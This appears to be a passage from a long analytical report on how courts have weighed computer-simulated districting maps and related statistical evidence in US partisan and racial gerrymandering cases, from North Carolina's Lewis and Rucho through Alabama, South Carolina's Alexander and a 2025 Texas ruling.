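| Jonathan Mattingly, Duke University | A Markov chain sample, tuned to resemble the real maps in compactness and splits, and scored with 17 elections. | Compared with the median simulated map, Democrats lost an average of 3.35 House seats and 1.94 Senate seats. No sampled map favored Republicans as much. |
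| Pegden | Small random changes to the real maps, keeping the same towns and counties whole. | More favorable to Republicans than 99.999 percent of the comparison maps in every run. |

Each method is open to an objection that another avoids. Chen's maps are tidier than real ones, so a critic could say he compared the legislature with an ideal. Mattingly deliberately made his maps as untidy as the real ones. His results depend on the Markov chain having mixed, which Pegden's theorem does not require. Pegden's maps stay close to the real map, so they don't show what a typical North Carolina map looks like, but Chen's and Mattingly's are meant to. The judges said the agreement between the methods "powerfully" reinforced the conclusion.

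The experts' agreement has limits because they shared some premises. They all scored maps with past statewide votes and left the legislature's partisan aim out of the rules. Leaving it out made sense here because the judges were asking whether a nonpartisan process could have produced the maps.

Chen and Mattingly found the same pattern in seat counts. In the 2016 election for attorney general, the Democrat won 50.2 percent of the vote. With those votes, Democrats won enough Senate seats to prevent a Republican supermajority in 99.999 percent of Mattingly's maps, but not in the real one. Chen raised the Democratic vote by the same amount in every district (a *uniform swing*). With 52.92 percent of the statewide vote, Democrats won a majority of the 120 House seats in more than 40 percent of his maps, but only 51 seats in the real one. In both studies, the gap between the simulated and real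 maps was widest near the point where control of a chamber would change hands.

The legislators pointed out that the real maps looked ordinary in some elections. Mattingly replied, and the judges agreed, that this is what a sensible gerrymander looks like. Packing Democrats into a few districts loses Republicans some seats when they win by a landslide and can spare them, but it protects their majority in a close election.

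The judges handled the argument better than the numbers. Mattingly put the probability of such a consistent Republican bias in the Senate map at 0.005 percent, which the judgment misstates as "five in a million" instead of fifty. It also describes the figure as the chance that legislators would have picked such a map without looking for it, which assumes they would have drawn one at random. The judges were also impressed that Mattingly had generated about 10<sup>108</sup> House maps, more than the number of atoms in the known universe. North Carolina's districts have to stay within fixed groups of counties, so a program can sample each group separately and combine the results, without drawing each statewide map individually. A thousand maps for each of ten groups already make 10<sup>30</sup> statewide maps, so the total is little evidence that the sample is representative.

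None of these slips affected the outcome, partly because the judges also had direct evidence. Thomas Hofeller, the Republican consultant who drew the maps, had died before the trial. His daughter handed over 22 of his storage devices in response to a subpoena. On them, the challengers' experts found spreadsheets in which he had scored draft districts with past election results. He counted the districts that were at least 53 percent Republican, 74 of 120 in one draft of the House map. He kept a list of "Pressure Points for GOP Incumbents" but no such list for Democrats. He colored precincts by party on his working maps. When two law students drew sample maps for Common Cause, a group that campaigns against gerrymandering, he scored their districts too and noted where Republicans could do better.

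Courts can rarely check a simulation against the mapmaker's own working papers. Here the simulations had suggested that someone designed the maps to hold a majority in close years, and the spreadsheets show Hofeller counting safe seats for that purpose. This is good evidence that the method can identify a real gerrymander, but it is only one case, and an easy one, since there was little dispute at trial that the maps were meant to help Republicans. According to the Brennan Center, a court later released more than 100,000 of Hofeller's files, from redistricting work across the country.

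In the *Legislative Defendants' Post Trial Brief* (2019), the legislators mainly argued that the simulations "Draw an Inappropriate Comparison." At trial, their lawyers suggested that the experts should have included other criteria, such as keeping communities of interest together. But the legislators had already stated, in a binding written answer, that they had used only the criteria their committees had adopted. The committees had considered communities of interest and left them out. The judges therefore gave these suggestions little or no weight.

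On September 3, 2019, the panel's members, who described themselves as coming from different regions and holding different political views, unanimously struck down the maps. They relied on several clauses of the state constitution, most importantly a 1776 provision that "All elections shall be free." Their rule had more parts than Pennsylvania's. A map was unlawful if legislators drew it mainly to favor one party's voters, it achieved that, and nonpartisan considerations could not explain the result. Simulations bear directly on the last two parts and indirectly on the first.

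### Rucho: how much is too much?

Ten weeks earlier, the U.S. Supreme Court had ruled on North Carolina's congressional map in *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019). Hofeller had drawn that map too. The legislator in charge had said openly that he wanted a map that would elect ten Republicans and three Democrats, only because he didn't think eleven and two was possible. Voters also challenged a Maryland map that Democrats had drawn to take a Republican seat.

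Chen and Mattingly had testified in the North Carolina case, and Justice Kagan's dissent reports their results. Chen drew 3,000 maps using the state's own criteria except partisan advantage, and scored them with the same elections Hofeller had used. Every one would have elected at least one more Democrat than the real map, and 77 percent would have elected three or four more. Mattingly used more general criteria, such as compactness and contiguity. Of his 24,518 maps, over 99 percent would have elected at least one more Democrat, and over 70 percent would have elected two or three more. The federal trial court had called Mattingly's analysis "strong evidence" and struck down the real map.

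The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, described both states' maps as highly partisan by any measure. A casebook note on *Rucho v Common Cause* points out that all the justices agreed on this.

Roberts's argument was about law. The federal Constitution gives state legislatures, which are political bodies, the job of drawing districts, and the Court's earlier cases had allowed them some partisan motives. A judge would therefore have to decide how much partisanship is too much, and Roberts found no standard for that in the Constitution. Fairness might mean seats in proportion to votes, more competitive districts, or districts that follow traditional criteria. These aims conflict, and he thought that choosing between them was a political decision.

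Justice Neil Gorsuch had raised a version of this worry at the oral argument when he asked whether the Court would end up deciding how far a map may stray from proportional representation, as the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg recounts in *Geometry, Inference, Complexity, and Democracy* (2020). Ensembles don't judge maps by proportional representation, and in a state like Massachusetts they can show that a lopsided result is normal. In *Lewis*, Chen found that Democrats might win fewer than half the seats with half the votes even under his nonpartisan maps, and he did not count that against the legislature.

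Kagan proposed taking the baseline from the state's own criteria. Judges would not need their own theory of fairness, because the legislature had already said what a map should do, and simulations would show what maps that follow those criteria look like when drawn without seeking partisan gain. The majority called this approach "indeterminate and arbitrary," according to the official summary of the opinion published by FindLaw. Roberts reasoned that different criteria would produce different baselines, so the same map might be lawful or unlawful depending on the mapmakers' stated goals.

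He was right that the baseline can move, as it did in the nine-cell state, but experts can measure how far it moves in a real state. Chen and Mattingly had used different criteria in North Carolina, and the real map was an outlier under both sets of criteria.

It is harder to decide how much partisan advantage is too much. Kagan wrote that judges routinely decide whether a harm is substantial, and that even without drawing an exact line they can see that a map worse than all 3,000 alternatives goes too far. Roberts replied that this was not a rule, and asked whether a map 20, 40 or 60 percent away from the median would be acceptable.

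Part of the difficulty is that an ensemble measures how extreme a map is in two ways, by its rank among the simulated maps and by the number of seats at stake. Mattingly's sample contained no Senate map as favorable to Republicans as the real one, yet the average effect was about two seats out of 50. With enough simulated maps, even a map with a small partisan tilt can rank as extreme. A legal limit on rank alone would therefore invalidate maps that hardly change who governs, while a limit on seats requires someone to pick a number.

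The majority's one complaint about the evidence itself was that some of the proposed tests required judges to forecast whether a party's advantage would last. Roberts doubted that anyone can predict elections so reliably, and joked that judges would have to "beat the point spread." This objection applies much less to the comparison Kagan relied on, which scores every map using the same past votes. The majority's reasoning did not depend on showing that the simulations were wrong.

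*Rucho* ended the federal cases, including one in Michigan where a trial court had just found Chen's data reliable. Roberts noted that states could still act through their own constitutions and laws. Mother Jones' *Kagan Slams Conservative Justices for Gerrymandering Ruling* (2019) quotes Kagan's question about the state courts, "what do those courts know that this Court does not?"

That October, the judges who had decided *Lewis* blocked the North Carolina congressional map that the Supreme Court had left standing in June. The legislature passed a replacement, and the judges' *Decision on New Congressional Districts* (2019) allowed its use in the 2020 elections. Both courts had considered the same map and the same statistical case against it, and differed only in that the state judges applied the North Carolina constitution and the Supreme Court applied the federal one.

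### A number from North Carolina's high court

After the 2020 census, the legislature drew new maps, and the challengers went back to the state courts with new simulations. In January 2022 a different panel of trial judges found that the legislature had intentionally drawn the maps to favor Republicans. The panel upheld them anyway, because it thought the state constitution gave judges no standard to apply. The state supreme court reversed that decision in February in *Harper v. Hall* (2022), with four Democratic justices in the majority and three Republicans dissenting.

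The majority tried to answer the question that the US Supreme Court had called unanswerable in *Rucho*. It listed several measures that courts could use and gave thresholds for two of them. Courts could presume that a map was constitutional if its mean–median difference was 1 percent or less, or if its efficiency gap was below 7 percent. A map outside those limits would lose this presumption but would not automatically fail.

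The efficiency gap counts *wasted* votes. Every vote for a losing candidate is wasted, and so is every vote for a winner beyond half the total. The gap is the difference between the two parties' wasted votes, divided by all the votes cast. Ellenberg shows that when all districts have the same turnout, it depends on only two things, a party's share of the vote $x$ and its share of the seats $y$:

$$\text{efficiency gap} = 2\left(x - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) - \left(y - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

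A positive result means that the map disadvantages the party. The three maps of the 50-voter state from the start of this report, where Party A has 40 percent of the vote, score as follows:

| | Seats for A | Efficiency gap | Mean–median difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1 | 2 of 5 | 10%, favoring A | 20 points, favoring B |
| Map 2 | 0 of 5 | 30%, favoring B | 0 |
| Map 3 | 3 of 5 | 30%, favoring A | 20 points, favoring A |

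Map 1 gives each party its proportional share of seats, yet it exceeds both limits, and it favors one party by one measure and the other party by the other. Map 2 gives Party A no seats, yet its mean–median score is perfect because every district is identical. No map could meet the 7 percent limit on the efficiency gap, because giving A one seat would produce a gap of 10 percent and every other seat split would produce a gap at least that large.

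The problem of scale remains in real states, which have more districts. One extra seat changes the efficiency gap by one divided by the number of seats. North Carolina had 14 congressional districts, so one seat changed the gap by about 7 percentage points. In the 120-seat state House, the same change took about eight seats. A 7 percent threshold was therefore much stricter for the congressional map than for the state House map.

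The right cutoff had already been in dispute in Pennsylvania. Christopher Warshaw, an expert there, calculated efficiency gaps of 24, 15 and 19 percent in the three elections under the 2011 map. Brobson accepted that the gap existed but agreed with McCarty that nobody had a principled way to decide when it is too large. He added that a close race produces a big gap in favor of whoever wins it.

The court that set the limits did not treat them as decisive. In December 2022, the same four justices rejected the legislature's revised state Senate map, even though trial judges had approved it after checking it against the limits.

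Republicans won two seats on the court in the November 2022 election, which gave them a five-to-two majority from January. The new majority reheard the case and overruled the 2022 decision in April 2023. Drawing heavily on *Rucho*, it held that the state constitution contains no standard for judges to decide a partisan gerrymandering claim. The clause "All elections shall be free" had not changed since the *Lewis* panel relied on it. Each party had won seven congressional seats in 2022 under a map the trial court imposed, and Republicans won ten of the 14 in 2024 under the legislature's next map.

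This complicates the idea that state constitutions supply the rule the federal one lacks. A phrase like "free elections" doesn't mention district lines, so judges have to decide whether it covers them, and their answers have often followed party lines. Challengers have a stronger case when the rule is explicit. In Utah, voters had approved a ban on partisan gerrymandering, and challengers who relied on it won in 2025.

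### Ohio: a written rule and no way to enforce it

Ohio's constitution was even more explicit, because voters amended it in 2015 and 2018 to restrict partisan maps. For the state legislature, a commission of elected officials must try to avoid plans drawn primarily to favor a party. It must also try to keep the share of districts leaning toward each party close to that party's statewide support. Over the previous decade, statewide support had been about 54 percent Republican and 46 percent Democratic. A congressional map that passes without enough support from the minority party may not "unduly" favor either party.

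The challengers' experts included Kosuke Imai, one of the developers of the sequential Monte Carlo method. He drew 5,000 alternatives to the congressional map, and none favored Republicans as much as the actual map did. In January 2022 the Ohio Supreme Court struck down the state legislative maps and the congressional map by four votes to three. The Republican chief justice, Maureen O'Connor, voted with the three Democrats. Over the next six months the same majority rejected four more sets of state legislative maps and a second congressional map.

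The commission's third set of state legislative maps had about as many Democratic-leaning districts as the 54–46 target required, but in 19 of those in the House, the Democratic vote share was only 50 to 52 percent. None of the Republican-leaning districts was that close. A slight shift toward Republicans would therefore give them many more seats than the target implied, and the court rejected these maps as well.

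The court could only reject the maps, because Ohio's constitution does not let it draw state legislative maps itself or order the commission to adopt a particular one. With the election approaching and no valid plan, a panel of federal judges ordered the state to use the third set, which the Ohio court had already found unconstitutional. The state also used the second congressional map that year, because the Ohio court did not strike it down until July, after the primary. In November Republicans won 67 of the 99 seats in the state House.

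## What happens when a simulation leaves out one of the mapmaker's aims?

Every simulation deliberately leaves out the aim under suspicion. The expert programs in the aims that the law allows and attributes any gap between the real map and the simulated ones to the missing aim. In *Lewis* the suspect aim was partisan advantage, so the experts were right to draw maps without it. In a racial-gerrymandering case the suspect aim is race, and partisan advantage is lawful. An expert who leaves out both can't tell which one caused the gap.

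Legislatures have many aims, so the other side can nearly always name one that the expert omitted. But an omitted aim explains the gap between the simulated maps and the real one only if the mapmaker pursued it and pursuing it would have moved the expert's measurement toward the real map by enough to matter. The U.S. Supreme Court faced this objection in *Allen v. Milligan* (2023), where a state relied on simulations, and in *Alexander*, where the challengers did, and the side relying on simulations lost both cases.

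### Alabama's two million maps

Alabama's 2021 congressional map stayed close to the previous one and again had only one majority-Black district out of seven. Black voters sued under Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act and offered eleven example maps with two majority-Black districts. The trial judges held that the state's map probably diluted Black votes.

On appeal, Alabama asked the Supreme Court to measure vote dilution against a "race-neutral benchmark." A program would draw a very large number of maps under the usual criteria, without racial data. The benchmark would be the average number of majority-Black districts in those maps, and a state whose map had about that many would not be liable for dilution.

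Alabama took its numbers from the challengers' own experts. The mathematician Moon Duchin had generated two million maps without racial data. None had two majority-Black districts, and many didn't have even one. Imai had generated 30,000 maps, and none of those had two.

Five of the nine justices rejected the benchmark. Chief Justice Roberts's main reason was legal. The test under Section 2, as the Court then read it, was whether a map gave minority voters less opportunity than others, whatever the motive, and a map can be typical of race-blind maps and still do that. In Alabama, Black voters gave their preferred candidates 92.3 percent of their votes on average, while white voters gave those candidates 15.4 percent, and the candidates usually lost where white voters were the majority.

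The Computational Redistricting Experts, three researchers who filed a brief supporting the challengers, gave an example from Minnesota. A program that drew compact districts but ignored county lines split 26 counties, while one that respected county lines split two. They argued that a program that ignores race similarly produces maps that fall short on equal opportunity.

Roberts also objected that the experts left out some of Alabama's criteria. Duchin made her maps for an academic article, using 2010 census data, and ignored town boundaries and communities of interest (areas whose residents have economic, social or historical ties). Roberts wrote that Imai left these out too.

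This part of the opinion is weaker, because Roberts didn't show that adding the missing criteria would have produced a second majority-Black district, and there is some evidence that it wouldn't have. Nicholas Stephanopoulos, a Harvard law professor, and Jowei Chen, whose simulations featured in the Pennsylvania and North Carolina cases, describe Imai's work in *Brief for Amici Curiae Nicholas O. Stephanopoulos and Jowei Chen*. They say he drew three sets of 10,000 maps, and that the last set avoided splitting the counties of the Black Belt, a community of interest at the center of the case. If those sets make up the 30,000 maps, respecting that community did not produce a second majority-Black district.

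Their account also weakens Alabama's use of the maps. Imai had required every map in two of the sets to include one majority-Black district, so those maps weren't race-blind. He had made all three sets to test a different claim, that Alabama had packed Black voters into one district.

Roberts then objected that the sample was too small. Alabama has at least a trillion trillion possible maps, he wrote, so two million "is not many maps at all," and nobody could know what the next million would show. Stephanopoulos and Chen replied that a representative sample, like an opinion poll's, resembles the whole no matter how large the whole is. They are right about proportions. If Duchin's maps had been two million independent draws, finding none with two majority-Black districts would mean, with 95 percent confidence, that such maps make up less than about 1.5 in a million of the distribution she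 sampled. Maps from a Markov chain are not independent, so the real limit is higher.

But a rare map can still exist. If one map in a trillion has two majority-Black districts, a state with a trillion trillion possible maps has a trillion like that, and a sample of two million would almost certainly miss them all. To pass the first step of the Section 2 test, the challengers only had to show that someone could draw such a map with reasonable districts, and they had drawn eleven such maps.

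Roberts's last main objection, which he had also made in *Rucho*, was that the benchmark depends on choices the law doesn't settle. Compactness alone has dozens of competing measures. The Computational Redistricting Experts point out that two ensembles with different settings may have quite different averages even when they broadly agree on which maps are extreme outliers. Alabama's benchmark was an average, so it was especially sensitive to these choices. Roberts added that simulations are not "categorically irrelevant" in voting-rights cases.

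The Court has since accepted part of what Alabama wanted, in the *Callais* rules on race-blind example maps and racial motive.

### Imai's maps of South Carolina

In *Alexander*, both sides agreed that South Carolina's legislature wanted to make coastal District 1 more Republican. They disagreed about whether the mapmakers used past votes or race to decide which voters to move.

On average, Imai's simulated maps did at least as well as the real map on equal population, compactness, and splits of counties and towns, and they kept incumbents in separate districts. In one set, only the part of the boundary inside Charleston County could move. The real District 1 contained 15,400 Black voters from that county, while the average simulated version contained 24,900, a difference of 2.9 standard deviations. Imai also let the whole boundary between Districts 1 and 6 vary, and then redrew the entire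 state while keeping District 6 between 45 and 50 percent Black. In nearly every simulation, District 1 had more Black residents than the real District 1. The trial judges cited these results as further support for their finding that race had predominated.

None of these simulations included the legislature's aim of creating a safe Republican seat. Sean Trende, the state's expert, found that District 1 would have voted for Joe Biden in 2020 in 91 percent of the simulated maps. The U.S. Supreme Court majority called the omission fatal, and it was right on this point, because Imai had compared the legislature's district mostly with districts that leaned Democratic. Race and party overlap so closely there that those districts would tend to have more Black residents even if nobody had looked at race.

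Justice Kagan, dissenting, did not defend the maps on this point. She wrote that Imai had designed them to answer the separate defense that ordinary criteria such as compactness explained the lines. In her view, the maps were irrelevant to whether race or party explained the lines.

Imai could have checked, as Chen had in two earlier cases. In Wake County, North Carolina, one county commission district was 54.3 percent Black, while the most heavily Black district in each of Chen's 500 simulated maps ranged from 34.8 to 53.1 percent. Chen then kept only the 60 maps where that district's Republican vote share was within two points of the real district's. The real district was still more heavily Black than any of those 60 districts, so partisanship didn't account for the difference.

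A similar filter could have been applied in South Carolina. If Trende's figure covers all 20,000 maps that the majority counted, Biden would have lost District 1 in about 1,800 of them. Neither the majority nor Kagan reports how many Black residents District 1 had in those maps. The filter might well have eliminated Imai's result, because the other Republican-leaning versions of the district in the record were about 17 percent Black, like the real one.

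The challengers explained the omission by saying that the state had not disclosed its partisan aim in time. The legislature's published criteria didn't mention it. Kagan quotes the Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, who testified before trial that making District 1 more reliably Republican was not his goal. She also quotes the lawyer for the Senate's redistricting subcommittee, who swore that there had been "no effort" to do so. By the time the state adopted a partisan defense, Imai had finished his work. The majority found it implausible that the defense had surprised the challengers. Only Democrats had voted against the map, and one Democratic senator had said in debate that the map was about packing Democratic voters.

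Both accounts fit the record, but they lead to different advice. The challengers had enough warning to run the simulations with and without the omitted aim, and doing so would have been prudent. But the judges in *Lewis* had held legislators to their written criteria. If a state can deny an aim before trial and rely on it afterward, an expert who models the stated aims will always be open to attack.

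### How much of the old district did the map keep?

The majority also faulted Imai for ignoring core retention. The real map kept 83 percent of District 1's core, while the average simulated map kept 69 percent, three standard deviations lower. The majority said it therefore couldn't rule out core retention as another explanation for the gap.

This objection had some basis. The legislature's published criteria included "constituent consistency," which is close to core retention. The old District 1 also had almost the same Black share as the new one, so maps that kept more of the old district would probably have put fewer Black residents in District 1 than Imai's did.

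But the legislature had not put core retention first. District 1 had about 818,000 residents and needed to lose about 88,000, so the state could have kept 89 percent of the residents in place. Instead it moved 140,000 people out and 53,000 in. Core retention also doesn't explain which residents the state moved out. Kagan points out that the part of Charleston County that the state removed was 23.8 percent Black, while the part it kept was 10.3 percent Black. The partisan aim might explain that difference.

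In *Milligan* the Court refused to let core retention defeat a Section 2 claim, because a state could then protect a discriminatory map by copying it every ten years. *Milligan* concerned a map's effects, but *Alexander* concerned the mapmaker's motive, and wanting to keep old districts together can be innocent. Keeping them together could still preserve discrimination if the old lines came from racial sorting, although a court had upheld South Carolina's previous map.

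Duchin's report had similar gaps. She measured whether the whole South Carolina map spread Black voters too thinly across districts, and concluded that it was "not plausible" that this was a side effect of partisan aims. The majority answered that parts of her analysis ignored party and core retention, and that a statewide study can't show why the legislature drew a particular district as it did. The challengers had used her report for their separate vote-dilution claim, and Kagan agreed that the report did not bear on the choice between race and party.

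### Two studies of who was moved

The political scientists Jordan Ragusa and Baodong Liu studied the people and precincts that the state had moved, rather than simulating maps, and they took party into account. Their methods came from earlier work by Stephen Ansolabehere of Harvard, who defended the methods in a brief with four other political science professors. One method compares the precincts that stayed in a district with those that entered or left. The other looks at which residents of all the counties the district touches ended up inside it.

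Ragusa used a regression to estimate how a precinct's size, its Biden votes in 2020, and its number of Black voters each affected its chance of being moved out of District 1, holding the other two factors constant. The chance was at most 20 percent for precincts with 100 to 500 Black voters and 60 percent for those with 1,500.

The majority objected that he had left out geography. A mapmaker can't easily move a precinct far from the boundary without breaking up the district. To see when such an omission matters, suppose that the chance of removing a precinct rises by $b$ for each Black resident and by $c$ for each unit of some factor that the expert left out. Suppose also that, among precincts alike in the other measured factors, the omitted factor rises by $d$ with each Black resident. A linear regression will then report

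$$\text{apparent effect of race} = b + c\,d$$

The omission does no harm if the mapmaker ignored the factor ($c = 0$) or if the factor is unrelated to race ($d = 0$). Otherwise, it distorts the apparent effect of race by $cd$. If $b = 0$, the entire apparent effect comes from the omission.

Geography influenced which precincts the state could move, so $c$ was not zero, but Kagan argued that it was small. District 1 was so narrow that nearly every precinct lay close to District 6, and the state moved precincts in groups anyway. The majority's example of a precinct the state could not move was deep inside District 6, but the question was which precincts the state had moved out of District 1.

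The majority made a better point in a footnote, which said that the legislature also wanted to unite Beaufort and Berkeley Counties inside District 1, so their precincts were not realistic candidates for removal. If those counties had fewer heavily Black precincts than Charleston, Ragusa's model would have attributed some of the effect of that aim to race. Running the model on Charleston County alone would have tested this.

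The majority also criticized how Ragusa measured party. He counted Biden's votes but not Donald Trump's, and the majority invented two precincts to show why this could mislead:

| | Precinct 1 | Precinct 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Voting-age residents | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| Black voting-age residents | 250 | 0 |
| Biden votes | 400 | 500 |
| Trump votes | 250 | 600 |
| Moved out of District 1 | Yes | No |

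Biden won Precinct 1 by 150 votes and lost Precinct 2 by 100, so a mapmaker who wanted a Republican district would move Precinct 1 without looking at race. But Biden received more votes in Precinct 2, so an analysis that counts only his votes would make the choice of Precinct 1 look racial.

Kagan answered that the example was fictional and probably unrepresentative, since 1,100 of the 1,250 adults in Precinct 2 would have had to vote. Nobody had raised the point in the trial court, so Ragusa never had a chance to respond.

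Even so, Ragusa's model probably overstated the effect of race, as the majority feared. Black voters in South Carolina overwhelmingly chose Biden, and the majority cited evidence that nonwhite voters turn out at lower rates. If two precincts have the same number of adults and the same number of Biden votes, the one with more Black residents will therefore tend to have fewer Trump votes and a larger Democratic margin. This means that $c$ and $d$ in the formula are both positive, which pushes the estimated effect of race upward. The majority's opinion doesn't show how large the overstatement was.

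The same problem affects a simpler comparison that Kagan cites. The state removed 62 percent of precincts with more than 1,000 Black voters but only 41 percent of those with more than 1,000 Biden voters. A large precinct can have 1,000 Biden voters and still favor Trump. The numbers are also small, since only five precincts in the old district had more than 1,000 of each.

Liu compared Black Democrats with white Democrats, using votes from the 2018 primaries for governor. The state moved 26 percent of the Black Democrats in the old District 1 out of the district, compared with 19 percent of the white Democrats. In the counties the district touched, 69 percent of white Democrats and 51 percent of Black Democrats ended up inside it.

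The majority replied that a mapmaker moves neighborhoods and can't pick out individual voters. This objection is serious, as an example shows. Suppose one precinct has 900 Black Democrats and 100 Republicans, and another has 500 white Democrats and 500 Republicans. A mapmaker who wants to lose Democrats and keep Republicans will move the first precinct out of the district. That removes all of the Black Democrats and none of the white ones, even though the mapmaker considered only party.

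The majority also preferred the 2020 presidential election to Liu's primaries because about 2.5 million people voted in it, compared with 610,000 in the primaries. Liu had explained, without dispute from Trende, that presidential races draw unusual voters and depend heavily on the candidates, which makes them a poorer guide to a district's usual leanings.

### Can two imperfect studies cover each other's gaps?

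Kagan thought the studies were strong enough together. One used 2020 data and the other 2018 data, and she wrote that "what is better than either is both." Ragusa looked at precincts and Liu at individual voters. She noted that the majority had faulted Ragusa for working with precincts and then faulted Liu for not doing so.

She was right about the choice of election. If a result depended on something peculiar to 2020, Liu's 2018 data probably wouldn't have shown it too. Ragusa's study also makes up for much of what Liu's leaves out. It compares whole precincts, so it would have counted the precinct with 900 Democrats as more Democratic than the one with 500.

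Neither Ragusa's nor Liu's study accounted directly for a precinct's location, so combining them wouldn't fill that gap. Adding Imai's maps, which did respect geography, wouldn't have solved this either. Party could explain Imai's result, and geography could explain part of Ragusa's and Liu's, so all three results could be correct even if race played no role. Only a single analysis that included both party and geography could have ruled that out.

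Kagan's strongest argument, in her U.S. Supreme Court dissent, was that Trende should have run the missing analysis himself. The trial had lasted nine days, with 24 witnesses and a 2,122-page transcript. The three judges had heard the experts and the mapmakers, and had not believed the mapmakers' denials that they used race. Trende had criticized Ragusa for ignoring geography and for using the number of Black residents instead of their percentage. But Kagan stressed that he never offered his own analysis showing that party explained the map, although he had Ragusa's data and computer code and could have changed whatever he thought was wrong.

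The majority held the lack of an alternative map against the challengers. Kagan replied that by the same logic the state's failure to rerun the code was an admission that race would still have mattered. The two failures are not quite equal, because the challengers had the burden of proof, but the trial judges had found that they met it. Justice Thomas found the majority's criticism of the experts persuasive but thought it was too detailed for clear-error review, so he did not join that part of the opinion, which had five votes.

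Trende's 91 percent came from testing his objection. He took an aim that Imai had left out, measured how far the omission had shifted the maps, and found a large shift in something closely tied to race. Nobody tested the net-vote objection, which might have undone Ragusa's finding or barely changed it. Subtracting Trump's votes from Biden's and rerunning the code would have shown which, but the Supreme Court reversed the racial-gerrymandering finding outright, so the trial judges never got to consider such a test.

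## Can statistics prove what a mapmaker intended?

Statistics can't help prove that a mapmaker used race if a mapmaker who cared only about party would have drawn the same lines. Justice Kagan gave an example of this in her dissent from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Callais*. A state has six districts. One is a circle in the middle of the state, and 90 percent of its residents are Black. The other five are 90 percent white. Black residents vote heavily for Democrats and white residents for Republicans. The legislature cuts the circle into six slices and puts one in each of six new districts.

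If everyone in the state is either Black or white, each new district is about 23 percent Black, and all six elect Republicans. A legislature might draw this map to win six Republican seats or to stop Black voters from electing anyone. An expert could simulate a million maps with six Republican seats and still not know which motive the legislature had, because all of them would have to break up the circle.

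Race and party overlap less than this in real states, so a map drawn for racial reasons can differ from one drawn for partisan reasons. The justices have spent 25 years deciding what kind of evidence of that difference a challenger must produce.

### The alternative-map rule

In *Easley v. Cromartie* (2001), the Supreme Court reversed a finding that North Carolina had sorted voters by race. The challengers had not shown that the legislature could have met its political goals with a different map that followed ordinary districting criteria about as well and produced greater racial balance. Challengers can show this most directly by drawing such a map. They can then argue that a legislature with only political goals could just as well have chosen it.

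In *Cooper v. Harris* (2017), Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that an alternative map is "often highly persuasive", but the Court did not require one. The mapmaker, Thomas Hofeller, whose files later surfaced in *Lewis*, testified that he had displayed only political data on his screen, yet his district came out almost exactly half Black. The trial judges didn't believe him, and the Supreme Court let their finding stand even though the challengers had offered no alternative map.

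Justice Samuel Alito, who had disagreed with that part of *Cooper*, wrote the majority opinion in *Alexander* seven years later. He told trial judges to draw an *adverse inference*, a conclusion against a party that fails to produce evidence it could have produced. Alito reasoned that any expert with a computer can make maps that control for past votes, so challengers who offer none have in effect conceded that they can't make one that supports their claim. He added that the inference may decide most cases where challengers lack direct evidence of motive or "extraordinarily powerful" circumstantial evidence.

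How much a missing map proves depends on how likely the challengers were to produce one if they could. Let $p$ be the probability, before the hearing, that a suitable map exists, and $s$ the probability that the challengers would offer it if it did. If they offer nothing, the probability that one exists falls to

$$\frac{p(1-s)}{1-ps}$$

Suppose $p$ is one half. If challengers who could draw the map would offer it 95 percent of the time, its absence lowers the probability to about 5 percent. If they were rushed and would offer it only 30 percent of the time, its absence lowers the probability only to about 41 percent. Alito's inference is therefore strong after a long trial with four well-paid experts, and weaker after a hurried hearing.

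The inference can also fail no matter how much time challengers have. In Kagan's example, no alternative map exists because any district with a Black majority would elect a Democrat. The lack of a map would then be no evidence about the legislature's motive, since the challengers could not have drawn one whatever that motive was.

### Texas: the Justice Department's letter

Judges had much more evidence about motive in the Texas case than in *Alexander*. Judge Jeffrey Brown wrote the majority opinion, *Memorandum Opinion and Order Granting Preliminary Injunction* (2025), which Judge David Guaderrama joined. By Brown's account, White House officials began urging Texas Republicans early in 2025 to redraw the congressional map, but many were reluctant because moving Republican voters into Democratic districts could weaken the seats those voters came from. On June 23, Governor Greg Abbott called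 a special session and left redistricting off the agenda.

On July 7, Harmeet Dhillon, who led the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, wrote to Abbott and the state's attorney general, claiming that four districts were unconstitutional "coalition districts" and threatening legal action. In a *coalition district*, no racial group has a majority, but minority groups together do. Dhillon relied on *Petteway v. Galveston County* (2024), in which the Fifth Circuit held that separate minority groups cannot combine their numbers to bring a vote-dilution claim. After that ruling, challengers in the Fifth Circuit could no longer use Section 2 to force a state to draw a coalition district, but a legislature could still choose to draw one. Dhillon was also wrong about one of the four districts, which was not a coalition district because it was 63.5 percent Hispanic. (All the racial percentages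 from Texas are shares of adult citizens.) Even the Texas attorney general's lawyers called the letter "ham-fisted" and "a mess."

Two days later, Abbott added redistricting to the agenda, citing the department's concerns. He told interviewers that he wanted to remove coalition districts and denied that he was meeting Trump's demand for more seats. One legislator described a district as "purposely altered" to have a Black majority. But the chair of the House redistricting committee told the media that he didn't care what was in the letter and that the bill was about "political performance."

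According to Brown, the bill's backers thought it would be easier to win support for new majority-Hispanic and majority-Black districts than for an openly partisan map. Both sides could use this explanation. If legislators talked about race to win support for a partisan map, their statements are weak evidence of why they wanted it. But they could make that argument only if the map contained such districts, and drawing them on purpose would have meant paying attention to race.

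### Three districts just over half

Adam Kincaid, whom the Republican National Committee had hired, drew nearly all of the map. He testified that he never looked at racial data while drawing it and followed political instructions, several of them from the White House:

- Every Republican incumbent had to keep the district they lived in.
- Incumbents in districts that Trump had won with at least 60 percent of the vote had to stay above that line, and other Republican incumbents' districts could not get weaker.
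- Five new districts had to be ones that Trump had carried by at least ten points in 2024 and that Senator Ted Cruz had also carried.

Kincaid went through the map district by district, without notes, and gave a nonracial reason for each choice. Brown called the performance compelling but did not believe that Kincaid had drawn the map without considering race, mainly because of three districts in which one group had gained a very small majority.

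| District | Group | Share in the 2021 map | Share in the 2025 map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Hispanic | 25.6% | 50.3% |
| 18 | Black | 38.8% | 50.5% |
| 30 | Black | 46.0% | 50.2% |

Brown accepted that this could happen once by luck, as it had when one of the challengers' own mapmakers drew a 50.1 percent Black district without trying. But Brown thought three times was very unlikely. Kincaid had also seen a draft of Dhillon's letter at the White House a week before she sent it, and his map did three of the four things she asked for.

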